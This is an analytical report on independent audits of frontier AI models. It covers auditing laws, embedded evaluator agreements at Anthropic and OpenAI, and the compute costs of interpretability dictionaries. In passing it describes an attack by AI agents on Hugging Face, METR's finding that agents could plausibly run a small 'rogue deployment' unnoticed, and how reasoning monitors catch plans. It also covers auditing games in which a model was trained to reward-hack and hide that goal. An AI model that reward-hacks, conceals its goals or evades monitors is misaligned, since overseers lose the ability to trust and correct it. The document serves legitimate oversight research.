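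California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act impose similar duties to publish and report, but neither requires an audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the difference as a move from self-reporting to independent verification.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois closely follows the California and New York thresholds. According to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 fall below this threshold. Anthropic may still count as a frontier developer because of its largest models, but duties that apply to each frontier model, such as the report required before release, might not cover most of its 2026 releases.

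California and Virginia have also started to regulate the auditors themselves. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on the bills, describes three measures enacted in 2026:

- California's SB 813 tells a state agency to convene working groups, which will write standards and procedures for "independent verification organizations".
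- California's AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.
- Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license auditors and to recommend a bill, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

None of the three requires a developer to undergo an audit. They could still affect interpretability work, because the standards will influence what counts as a competent audit. If the working groups write standards only for reviewing documents and running behavioural tests, an auditor who wants to spend $20,000 on tools for reading activations will have trouble convincing the client that the audit needs them.

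### The EU and the federal government

Cooley groups parts of the EU's AI Act with the laws that rely on developers to assess themselves. This is true of the Act's basic duty, under which developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of California's, so the Act covers many models that the state laws miss.

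But the Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can do this when a developer's documents aren't enough to determine whether it has complied, or to investigate a risk with EU-wide effects. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. That wording seems broad enough to cover activations, though the Act doesn't name them. The Act also sets no schedule for these evaluations, so a developer might go years without one.

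Developers can show that they comply by signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025). Signatories agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. They also agree to give evaluation teams adequate access, time, staff and compute. The Code doesn't define "adequate" in GPU-hours, so the auditor of a large model has little basis for objecting if the developer offers enough compute for a probe but not for a dictionary.

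| Law | Status in December 2026 | Outside audit | Are internals in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Every year from 2028 | Only as far as checking compliance requires |
| California SB 53 | In force | Not required | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted and amended | Not required | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted | Not required; auditors need standards and registration | Depends on the standards |
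| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted | Not required; a commission is studying licences | Undecided |
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | At the Commission's discretion; Code signatories also use external evaluators | Possibly |

No federal law requires audits of this kind. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the Illinois Act the first in the country to require them. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would go further than the Illinois Act by having the Department of Energy test advanced models and letting it demand their code and weights. With the weights, government testers could use any of the methods described so far. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

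The federal government has obtained a voluntary pledge instead. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that companies signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence promised to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That promise could cover anything from outsiders reading a company's risk report to outsiders working in its offices, and the main developers have interpreted it in different ways.

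### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). At the $20,000 per person-month assumed earlier, a team of six would cost $1.44 million a year, excluding compute.

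Anthropic's stated reason is that it wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything behind them. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and compute, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can look at that material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

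The terms have improved quickly. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. Under the October terms, Anthropic can require redactions but can't block a report.

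Redactions can still remove most of the key evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and included a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

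Redactions could be a particular problem for interpretability. An attribution graph or a list of neurons reveals something about how the model works, which a competitor might find useful. If the developer removes such evidence, readers have to trust the auditor's interpretation of it, even though these measurements are easy to misread.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison with bank supervisors, arguing that METR has too few staff, too little independence, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab employees. Gyges writes that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

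Gyges published this criticism a month before Anthropic announced its terms. METR's freedom to report that most of the evidence was missing answers a small part of it, but Anthropic could still send METR's staff home, which a bank can't do with its supervisors. More staff would help with only one of Gyges's complaints. Fixing the others would take a law or a contract that the company couldn't easily end.

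### The OpenAI pilots

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access. The four agreements OpenAI announced in November are narrower and differ in what they offer to interpretability auditors.

| Assessor | Length | Subject | Stated access to model internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months, six people | Whether models try to subvert controls | Models and training checkpoints; activations not mentioned |
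| Transluce | Six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Raw reasoning text; activations not mentioned |
| METR | Not announced | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | Checkpoints; activations not mentioned |
| Goodfire | Not announced | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Yes |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of one agreement. From early December, Transluce staff can use a few models on site, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and can read transcripts from earlier training and test runs. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the cost of compute.

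OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI refused. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes to that committee. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a deeper assessment in early 2027.

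Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has similar limits. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main terms. OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI also provides the tools and compute for Apollo's independent tests.

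Goodfire is the only one of the four assessors whose announced task is to analyse model internals. It has the clearest access to them, but its assignment least resembles an audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some results. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. But he also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests Goodfire values its independence.

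Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because they are voluntary, but concludes that they don't meet Altman's pledge. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) agree. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, points out that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

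Talking to the company's staff can save auditors a lot of compute. Someone who has already studied the model might be able to tell them which layer is worth training a natural language autoencoder on, or give them a dictionary that the company has already trained.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Its protocols also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, two safeguards that *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends.

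Developers also have a reasonable security argument for limiting access. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole one of METR's API keys earlier in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. The theft of a frontier model's weights would be much more serious than the theft of a key for public models, so it makes sense for developers to keep auditors on site. Even an auditor with enough money to rent its own chips then has to depend on the developer's.

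### When the auditor gets to look

Traditional external testing starts shortly before release, when the model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A model may do harm while only the developer is using it. Apollo's example is the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents, which arose well before the final version of a model. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, and a finished model may recognise that it is being tested.

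Auditors who follow a model through training have to examine several checkpoints. Training a natural language autoencoder on one layer of the large model would cost $20,000 by the earlier estimate, so training a new one for each of ten checkpoints would cost $200,000. Reusing the first autoencoder, where that works, would avoid most of the cost.

The broadest outside assessment so far, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, was done without reading activations and covered four companies instead of a single model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and describes access to the most capable internal models at each. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have hidden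 a large one from an active investigation.

METR based this on benchmarks, open-ended tasks, reported incidents and tests of the companies' monitoring. It also relied on the models' design, which prevented them from carrying out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. Monitors that read the text therefore had a good chance of catching a complicated plan. If a future model could do that reasoning silently, much of this evidence would be weaker, and an assessor would have a stronger reason to pay for tools that read activations.

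### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. The levels depend on how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the audit provides | Access and effort |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mostly about one system, relying heavily on information from the company | A time-limited audit, equal to the best current practice |
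| AAL-2 | A wider view of risks across the company, with less reliance on its statements | More non-public information |
| AAL-3 | Conclusions that depend on fewer assumptions | Broader access to systems and processes; not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Continuous verification; not yet feasible |

The proposal recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors' access should grow with the level of assurance and may include model internals, training processes, records of how the company uses its compute, and interviews with staff. According to the proposal, costs will probably rise with each level, though automation may reduce some of them.

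The levels mainly measure how much the auditor has to trust the company, while studying internals reduces how much the auditor has to trust the model's answers. The levels therefore don't correspond neatly to interpretability methods. An auditor could train a large dictionary and still provide only AAL-1, because the company might have supplied the wrong checkpoint or left out a system that changes the model's behaviour in use. An AAL-2 audit might consist mostly of work on governance and security.

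That would also change the compute budget at AAL-4, because an auditor who suspects deception would have to keep confirming that the model on the test servers is the one customers use. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks as the model or the software around it changes. It therefore recommends that findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. An annual audit like Illinois's could be out of date for most of the year.

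Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, doubts that auditors can verify safety claims yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to confirm or disprove, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore argues that outsiders should investigate open questions and publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge it.

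*Frontier AI Auditing* accepts part of this, since it says audits need meaningful standards to measure companies against. But the two approaches imply different budgets. Checking that a developer ran the probes it promised is a limited task that takes a predictable amount of compute. Finding out whether a model has a hidden goal has no clear stopping point, because a researcher who finds nothing can always argue for a larger dictionary or more prompts. An auditor looking for hidden goals therefore needs to set a compute limit in advance.

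### What investigations have cost

METR's two figures are the best available guide to such a limit. METR describes its work on the Hugging Face incident as a brief independent investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It spent $400,000 on API credits in six days, or about $67,000 a day. Sixty days at that rate would cost $4 million. If METR's estimate of over $10 million for a rigorous version is also mostly for credits, that version would spend at least two and a half times as much per day, as well as lasting longer.

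Both figures show how much a serious investigator was willing to spend to answer questions about one incident. They aren't prices for interpretability work, because API credits pay for a model's text output, and their price includes the provider's overheads and any profit.

Other engagements have been much smaller. METR's *Updates* describes two three-week exercises. In the first, a METR employee tested Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. In the second, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. At $20,000 per person-month, their time would cost about $14,000 for the first exercise and $28,000 for the second. Both teams found new vulnerabilities. Permission to work inside each company was probably much harder to get than the money.

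METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. That would pay for seven investigations at $10 million each, with almost nothing left for its other research. AI companies also give METR free access and tokens, which reduces its expenses but makes part of its capacity depend on them.

Government bodies' budgets vary widely. The UK AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year in 2025. Congress allotted up to $10 million in fiscal 2024 to the institute that later became the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). One investigation on the scale of METR's larger estimate would have used that entire allotment. The EU's AI Office, which would carry out the Commission's evaluations, gets technical assistance from METR.

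The companies could afford much more. A developer that just meets the Illinois Act's revenue threshold has $500 million in revenue. Spending $10 million would take 2% of that, and spending $400,000 would take less than 0.1%. Larger developers would spend a far smaller share. The Act lets the company and the auditor it hires settle the auditor's budget, so these percentages indicate what a legislature could reasonably demand, not what auditors will get.

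### Three budgets

These figures suggest three budgets for auditing one model version. The smallest, $400,000, is what METR spent on credits in six days. The largest, $10 million, is the low end of METR's estimate for a rigorous investigation. The middle budget, $2 million, is five times the smallest and a fifth of the largest. It would pay for a team the size of Apollo's for four months and leave about three-quarters of the money for compute.

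The table assumes staff cost $20,000 per person-month and H100s cost $2.95 an hour. The first two budgets use the team sizes and durations of actual engagements at OpenAI. The third uses METR's duration and assumes a team of 20.

| Budget | Team | Staff cost | Left for compute | GPU-hours | H100s in constant use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | 2 people, 3 weeks | $28,000 | $372,000 | 126,000 | 250 |
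| $2 million | 6 people, 4 months | $480,000 | $1.52 million | 515,000 | 180 |
| $10 million | 20 people, 2 months | $800,000 | $9.2 million | 3.1 million | 2,100 |

The three compute budgets equal about 0.2%, 0.7% and 4.5% of the 69 million GPU-hours assumed for training the large reference model. These are upper limits, because they leave nothing for failed runs on unfamiliar systems, idle chips or the AI agents that now do much of the analysis. Agents could take a large part of the money, judging by METR's bill for credits.

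The chips in the last column may be the hardest part of the budget to obtain. An auditor of a closed model usually can't take the weights elsewhere, so the $10 million audit depends on the developer setting aside about 2,100 chips for two months. The developer would otherwise use them for research or customers, and it can refuse under the voluntary agreements.

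## How does the total bill grow with model size, and which audits could pay it?

An auditor could train a modest dictionary for every layer of the large reference model for about $211,000, roughly a thousandth of what training the model would cost. With a billion features per layer, training the dictionaries would take twice as much compute as training the model. Nobody knows how many features an audit needs, and that uncertainty affects the bill more than the price of chips or the number of tokens.

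### An estimate for the three reference models

The table applies the earlier cost formulas to the small, medium and large reference models, using 10 billion tokens, the same assumed H100 speed and a price of $2.95 per GPU-hour. The modest dictionaries have 32 features per unit of width, or 65,536 features per layer in the small model, 172,032 in the medium and 524,288 in the large. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has the same number of features per layer and uses dense training.

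The shares assume that developers trained all three models on 52 trillion tokens, which is how many the large model could process in training with 10^26 operations. All the figures are the author's estimates, not measurements.

| Work | Model | Operations | GPU-hours | Cost | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect activations | Small | 1.6×10^19 | 11 | $33 | 0.006% |
| | Medium | 4.3×10^20 | 299 | $880 | 0.006% |
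| | Large | 6.4×10^21 | 4,470 | $13,200 | 0.006% |
| SAE on every layer, 32 features per unit of width | Small | 2.6×10^20 | 179 | $530 | 0.10% |
| | Medium | 6.9×10^21 | 4,780 | $14,100 | 0.10% |
| | Large | 1.0×10^23 | 71,600 | $211,000 | 0.10% |
| SAE on every layer, 16.8 million features each | Small | 6.6×10^22 | 45,800 | $135,000 | 26% |
| | Medium | 6.7×10^23 | 466,000 | $1.4 million | 10% |
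| | Large | 3.3×10^24 | 2.3 million | $6.8 million | 3.3% |
| SAE on every layer, 1 billion features each | Small | 3.9×10^24 | 2.7 million | $8.1 million | 1,570% |
| | Medium | 4.0×10^25 | 27.8 million | $82 million | 600% |
| | Large | 2.0×10^26 | 137 million | $403 million | 197% |
| Dense CLT, 32 features per unit of width | Small | 1.2×10^21 | 850 | $2,500 | 0.5% |
| | Medium | 1.1×10^23 | 77,600 | $229,000 | 1.7% |
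| | Large | 2.7×10^24 | 1.8 million | $5.4 million | 2.7% |

An auditor who trains any of these dictionaries also has to collect the activations, so the modest set for the large model costs about $224,000 in total.

### Why the share can stay the same

If a dictionary has r features per unit of width, the cost of training one for every layer simplifies to

r × P × T operations,

where P is the model's parameter count and T is the number of tokens the dictionaries train on. The bill therefore grows in proportion to the parameter count. Training the model takes 6 × P × D operations, where D is the number of tokens its developer used. Dividing one by the other cancels P and leaves r × T ÷ (6 × D), which is why the modest dictionaries take 0.10% of training compute at all three sizes.

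Sharkey and colleagues expected dictionaries to need a relatively large amount of compute because they typically have more parameters than the layer they describe. The modest dictionaries here together have more than five times as many parameters as the model, but training them takes little compute because it uses 10 billion tokens, compared with 52 trillion for the model.

Sharkey and colleagues left open whether the relative compute grows more slowly or more quickly than the model. The answer depends on how many features larger models need and whether their dictionaries need more text. The next table shows how the compute changes when a model becomes ten times as large, with depth and width growing in proportion. Where the number of tokens rises, it grows as the number of features to the power 0.65, the trend Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4.

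| Features per layer | Tokens for the dictionaries | Growth with parameters | Cost for a model ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to width | Fixed | P | 10 times |
| In proportion to width | Rising | P^1.22 | 16 times |
| In proportion to parameters | Fixed | P^1.67 | 46 times |
| In proportion to parameters | Rising | P^2.32 | 207 times |
| Dense CLT, in proportion to width | Fixed | P^1.33 | 22 times |

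Training the larger model takes ten times the compute if the developer uses the same text, or 100 times if the text grows with the model. With the same text, the ratio of dictionary compute to training compute rises in every row except the first. If the text grows, the ratio falls unless the number of features grows with the number of parameters and the number of tokens rises too.

Some evidence supports the rows with higher totals. In tests by Gao and colleagues, larger models needed more features to reach the same reconstruction error, and adding features reduced that error more slowly. But reconstruction error is an imperfect measure of what an auditor needs, and many of the extra features may only duplicate neurons.

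In a statement quoted by DailyAI, Anthropic said it thought its 34-million-feature dictionary was probably still orders of magnitude short of a full set, and that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model. The table is consistent with this if "orders of magnitude" means billions of features, because for the large model, dictionary training takes more compute than model training above about 509 million features per layer.

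Even that assumes 10 billion tokens would be enough. OpenAI used 40 billion for its 16-million-feature dictionary, and extending Gao and colleagues' trend from there gives about 570 billion tokens for a billion features. The dictionaries would then take more than 100 times as much compute as the model. The trend could easily fail to hold that far, but it shows that a complete dictionary would take too much compute for an audit if Anthropic was right about the number of features.

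At a fixed width, the cost of a dense CLT grows with the square of the model's depth. Sparse kernels would, at best, cut the cost of the large model's CLT from $5.4 million to about $109,000, but the saving depends on how few features are active. Draye and colleagues found that with 32 features per unit of width, their sparse decoder was faster only when fewer than about 100 features were active.

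Parameter count can also be a poor guide to the compute an audit needs when the model is a mixture of experts. The compute needed to train SAEs on the activations passed between layers depends on the model's depth and width, so adding experts doesn't increase it. Training a transcoder for each expert, however, would take more compute with every expert added.

### The argument about human effort

AI safety researchers earlier debated the cost of people's time instead of compute. Some argued that the difficulty of explaining how a network's parts produce its behaviour would grow faster than the network, so human work would make up a growing share of the total cost. One rough calculation estimated that understanding a single image classifier had taken ten person-years at $250,000 each, which was 50,000 times the cost of training it (about $50). Others replied that training costs also grow faster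 than parameter counts, so the ratio might not get worse.

At that ratio, understanding the large reference model would cost $10 trillion. The same work would surely cost less today because language models now write labels and run investigations. But a $10 million audit would cost only about 5% as much as training the model, and nobody has shown that this is enough to understand a frontier model as thoroughly as those researchers understood their classifier. Auditors with that budget therefore have to limit themselves to answering particular questions.

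### Checking the estimate against Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind's first *Gemma Scope* release used about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B, which seems hard to reconcile with the 0.10% in the table.

The gap comes mostly from the number of dictionaries in the release. By the formula, training one dictionary with 131,072 features on each of the 9B model's 42 layers takes about 0.45% of the model's training compute. This exceeds 0.10% mainly because the reported totals imply that Gemma 2 9B trained on about 8 trillion tokens, not 52 trillion. Training dictionaries at three places in each layer raises the share to 1.4%, and training each at five sparsity levels raises it to 7%. The rest of the compute went to other dictionary sizes and other models.

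The whole release took 33 times as much compute as the single set of dictionaries. The same multiple would raise the large model's bill from $211,000 to about $7 million. An auditor doesn't need everything Lieberum and colleagues built for other researchers, but may have to pay for several sets if they don't know which place in the model or sparsity level will work.

Lieberum and colleagues also reported that their hardware ran at about 51% of its peak speed while training a dictionary with 131,072 features. The 40% assumed here is therefore achievable, at least for a team with its own chips and software.

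### What could change the bill

The next table starts from the $224,000 bill for the large model and changes one assumption at a time, except where it combines two.

| Assumption | Estimated bill |
|---|---|
| As calculated | $224,000 |
| 40 billion tokens instead of 10 billion | $897,000 |
| $2.50 per GPU-hour | $190,000 |
| $5.97 per GPU-hour | $454,000 |
| Chips 2.6 times slower than assumed | $583,000 |
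| Tuning that adds 2.1 times the cost of the final runs | $705,000 |
| Slower chips and tuning | $1.8 million |
| Ten checkpoints, with new dictionaries for each | $2.2 million |

Chip prices depend on how the auditor rents. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. In October 2026, IntuitionLabs found Runpod and Lambda both listing H100s at $3.99, while Amazon charged $5.97 for prepaid blocks of time and $6.88 on demand. An auditor who needs hundreds of chips for three weeks probably can't get the one-year price. Even at $2.50 an hour, the larger dictionaries would cost $5.7 million and the dense CLT $4.6 million, both too much for a small budget.

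The slower speed comes from Goodfire's single-chip test, described earlier. The tuning allowance comes from Shabalin and Piotrowski, who used about 140 hours on H200 chips to train five transcoders on all layers of Gemma 3 4B. Their earlier training and sweeps on a single layer took about 300 hours. The allowance is probably too high for a 100-layer model, since tuning on one layer doesn't take more compute when the model has more layers. But an auditor who budgets only for the final runs will probably run out of money.

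### Storage and repeated text

Storing activations can cost more than compute. For the large model, activations from all layers for 10 billion tokens would fill 32.8 petabytes, which would cost $655,000 a month at the assumed $20 per terabyte. The auditor can avoid storing them by training all 100 dictionaries while the model runs. But even with 16-bit weights and 8-bit running averages, the dictionaries would fill the memory of 86 H100s, not counting working space or the chips for the model itself.

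Another option is to store fewer activations and reuse them. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) fixed the total amount of SAE training and varied how much of it used fresh activations. In their main experiments on one layer of Llama-3.1 8B, some SAEs trained on every activation once and others trained on a small set up to 128 times. Very small sets worked badly no matter how often they were repeated, but beyond a certain size, repeating a set was almost as good as adding new text.

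The number of different tokens needed grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary size. With 1.28 billion training tokens in total, about 20 million different tokens were enough for 16,000 features, and about 160 million for 128,000. The same pattern appeared in other layers and in three Qwen models. If it continues to 524,288 features, the large model's dictionaries would need 640 million to 1.3 billion different tokens. Even the higher figure would reduce storage to 4.2 petabytes, which would cost $84,000 a month. Using fewer different tokens wouldn't save much compute, because the SAEs would still train on 10 billion tokens in total and collecting activations is only about 6% of the bill.

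Koriagin and colleagues point out that reusing activations can't teach an SAE a feature that never appears in the stored text. If a feature occurred independently at an average rate of once per billion tokens, a set of 1.28 billion tokens would miss it 28% of the time, while 10 billion fresh tokens would almost always include it. Missing one such feature would barely change the average reconstruction error, which the researchers used to judge whether a set was large enough. An auditor who reuses activations should therefore add text in which the behaviour of concern is likely to appear.

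Compression also reduces storage. Draye and colleagues stored activations as 8-bit numbers and compressed the files, which made them up to 3.6 times smaller but introduced a 12.5% error.

### Long agent transcripts

Reading a long transcript is cheap, but tracing an action in it can be very expensive. An agent's transcript might contain 100,000 tokens. Running the large model over it would cost about 20 cents, including attention's comparisons between tokens, which increase the compute by about half. Running the modest dictionaries' encoders on every layer would raise the cost to about 55 cents, so an auditor could read 10,000 such transcripts for $5,500.

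For a transcript of a million tokens, the model run alone would cost about $8. That is 40 times the cost for a transcript a tenth as long, because attention takes most of the compute at the longer length.

Patching each of the large model's attention heads and feed-forward parts would cost about $2,600 for the 100,000-token transcript. A full attribution graph could cost up to $4.7 million, since its cost grows with the square of the transcript's length. Limiting the graph to 10,000 features would lower that maximum to about $2,000. Auditors of agents can therefore afford to record activations for many transcripts. But they should find the important step before tracing anything, and cut the transcript to the relevant part if that doesn't change the model's behaviour.

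### What the three budgets buy

The three earlier budgets leave $372,000, $1.52 million and $9.2 million for compute after staff costs. METR spent its $400,000 on API credits, so the budgets show what a serious investigation might spend, not how many chips METR could have rented.

The next table shows what each budget could buy for the large model if all its compute money went to one kind of work.

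| Work on the large model | $400,000 budget | $2 million budget | $10 million budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model versions with new modest dictionaries | 1 | 6 | 41 |
| The same, with chips 2.6 times slower | 0 | 2 | 15 |
| Layers with a 16.8-million-feature dictionary | 5 | 22 | All 100 |
| Dense CLTs at the calculated price | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The $400,000 budget can pay for modest dictionaries on every layer only if the work runs almost as efficiently as the formula assumes. Labeling their 52 million features would cost another $46,000 with EleutherAI's cheaper method, or $671,000 with both of the longer tests. A small audit would do better to train dictionaries for a few layers, or start with neurons and label only what matters to its question.

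The $2 million budget could pay for training the modest set at the slower speed and for labeling and testing every feature, with about $270,000 left over. It is the smallest of the three budgets that can cover a broad search without relying on everything going well, but it can't pay for the larger dictionaries on every layer.

The $10 million budget covers those larger dictionaries only if the calculated price is right. Training on 40 billion tokens, as OpenAI did for a dictionary of about this size, would raise the cost to $27 million. The dense CLT's 44 trillion parameters wouldn't fit in the memory of the budget's 2,100 H100s, even though its price seems affordable. With 16-bit weights and 8-bit running averages, the CLT would need 177 terabytes, and the chips have 168. Sparse kernels wouldn't solve this, because the chips would still have to hold all the weights.

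These sums are comparable to the cost of other testing. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) suggested that thorough and timely tests of new models' capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year, because reasoning models do better when testers spend more on running them. Cottier also found that the price of a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. That makes behavioural testing of an old capability cheaper, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations needed to build a dictionary for a new model.

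### Auditing every version

An auditor who follows a model through training would pay $2.2 million for new modest dictionaries at ten checkpoints, which is more than the middle budget leaves for compute.

Adapting the old dictionaries, as McDougall and colleagues did for chat models, would be much cheaper. Assuming adaptation takes a tenth of the tokens, each later version costs about $22,000, and ten versions cost $426,000 in total. The middle budget could then cover dozens of versions, and even the smallest could cover seven. Auditors would probably run out of analysts' time before they ran out of compute.

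Auditors can also compare two versions of a model with a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on both versions' activations at once, to see which features they share. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that comparing two training checkpoints took about six hours on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, and comparing three took about 12 hours. Each crosscoder had 16,384 features and was trained on about 400 million tokens.

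Running two versions of the large reference model over the same amount of text would cost about $1,060, and training such a small crosscoder would add only a few dollars. A one-layer crosscoder with 524,288 features, trained on 10 billion tokens, would cost about $31,000, nearly all of it for running the two versions.

However, the small crosscoders lost a lot of information. Replacing the models' activations with the reconstructed ones raised the loss by 0.15 to 0.48, which is like making each correct next token 14% to 38% less likely. If a crosscoder finds no worrying difference between two versions of a model, it may have failed to reconstruct one that exists.

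### When the developer supplies the dictionary

An auditor who gets dictionaries from the developer can spend nearly the whole budget investigating the model. For the large model, this would save the smallest audit about 60% of its compute budget. The developer would pay only about 0.1% of what it spent on training.

Google DeepMind has already shared dictionaries for its open models in the two *Gemma Scope* releases. But according to its *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team has given lower priority to fundamental research on tools like SAEs, so auditors can't assume that every developer will have up-to-date dictionaries to share.

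An auditor who uses the developer's dictionary is trusting the company under audit to supply a good one. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs trained on ordinary text generally lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats had them. A developer that trained its dictionary on the wrong text could therefore hide a behaviour from the auditor without knowing it. A dishonest developer could choose such text deliberately, or train many dictionaries and hand over the one that reveals least.

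Some checks are cheap. The auditor can repeat OpenAI's test of substituting the dictionary's output for the real activations, which would cost about $130 in model runs for a million tokens per layer. The auditor can also compare the errors on suspicious prompts with those on ordinary ones, since information missing from the dictionary should show up as error. But dictionaries that nobody has tampered with also make systematic errors. Sharkey and colleagues report that the error is often partly predictable from the activation, which means the dictionary has missed some real structure. A large error is therefore a reason to investigate but isn't evidence of tampering.

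A stronger check is to train new dictionaries for five layers that the developer can't predict. This would cost about $24,000, roughly a tenth the price of the full set. The new dictionaries would be hard to compare with the originals feature by feature, because Shabalin and Piotrowski found that changing only the random starting point changed most transcoder features. The auditor should therefore test whether both sets reveal the same behaviours.

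If the developer has to deliver the dictionary before it learns the auditor's questions, it can't tailor the dictionary to them. Letting the auditor choose part of the training text would also make deliberate omissions harder. An auditor who suspects that the developer is hiding something should still build at least some of the tools independently and budget for them from the start.

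## What do expensive internal checks find that cheaper tests miss?

Researchers have tested auditing tools on models with deliberately planted flaws. In the broadest comparison described here, the most helpful tools did not read activations. An investigating agent found the flaw in 58% of its attempts with the best of these tools, compared with 35.5% when it could only chat with the model. On real frontier models, Anthropic has used internal checks mainly to test whether a model's stated reasons match its internal state. It considers the results from its most serious recent case inconclusive on their own.

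### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers train a flaw into a model, and investigators who don't know what the flaw is try to find it. The researchers know the flaw, so they can score the investigators and compare their tools.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues planted a tendency to reward-hack in a model and trained it to conceal this objective. Reward-hacking means earning high scores in training without doing what the trainers wanted. Three of the four human teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), but four teams are too few to separate the value of a tool from the skill of the people using it. People also can't repeat the audit once they know the answer, so Bricken and colleagues gave the same model to AI agents, which can repeat it many times with no memory of earlier attempts.

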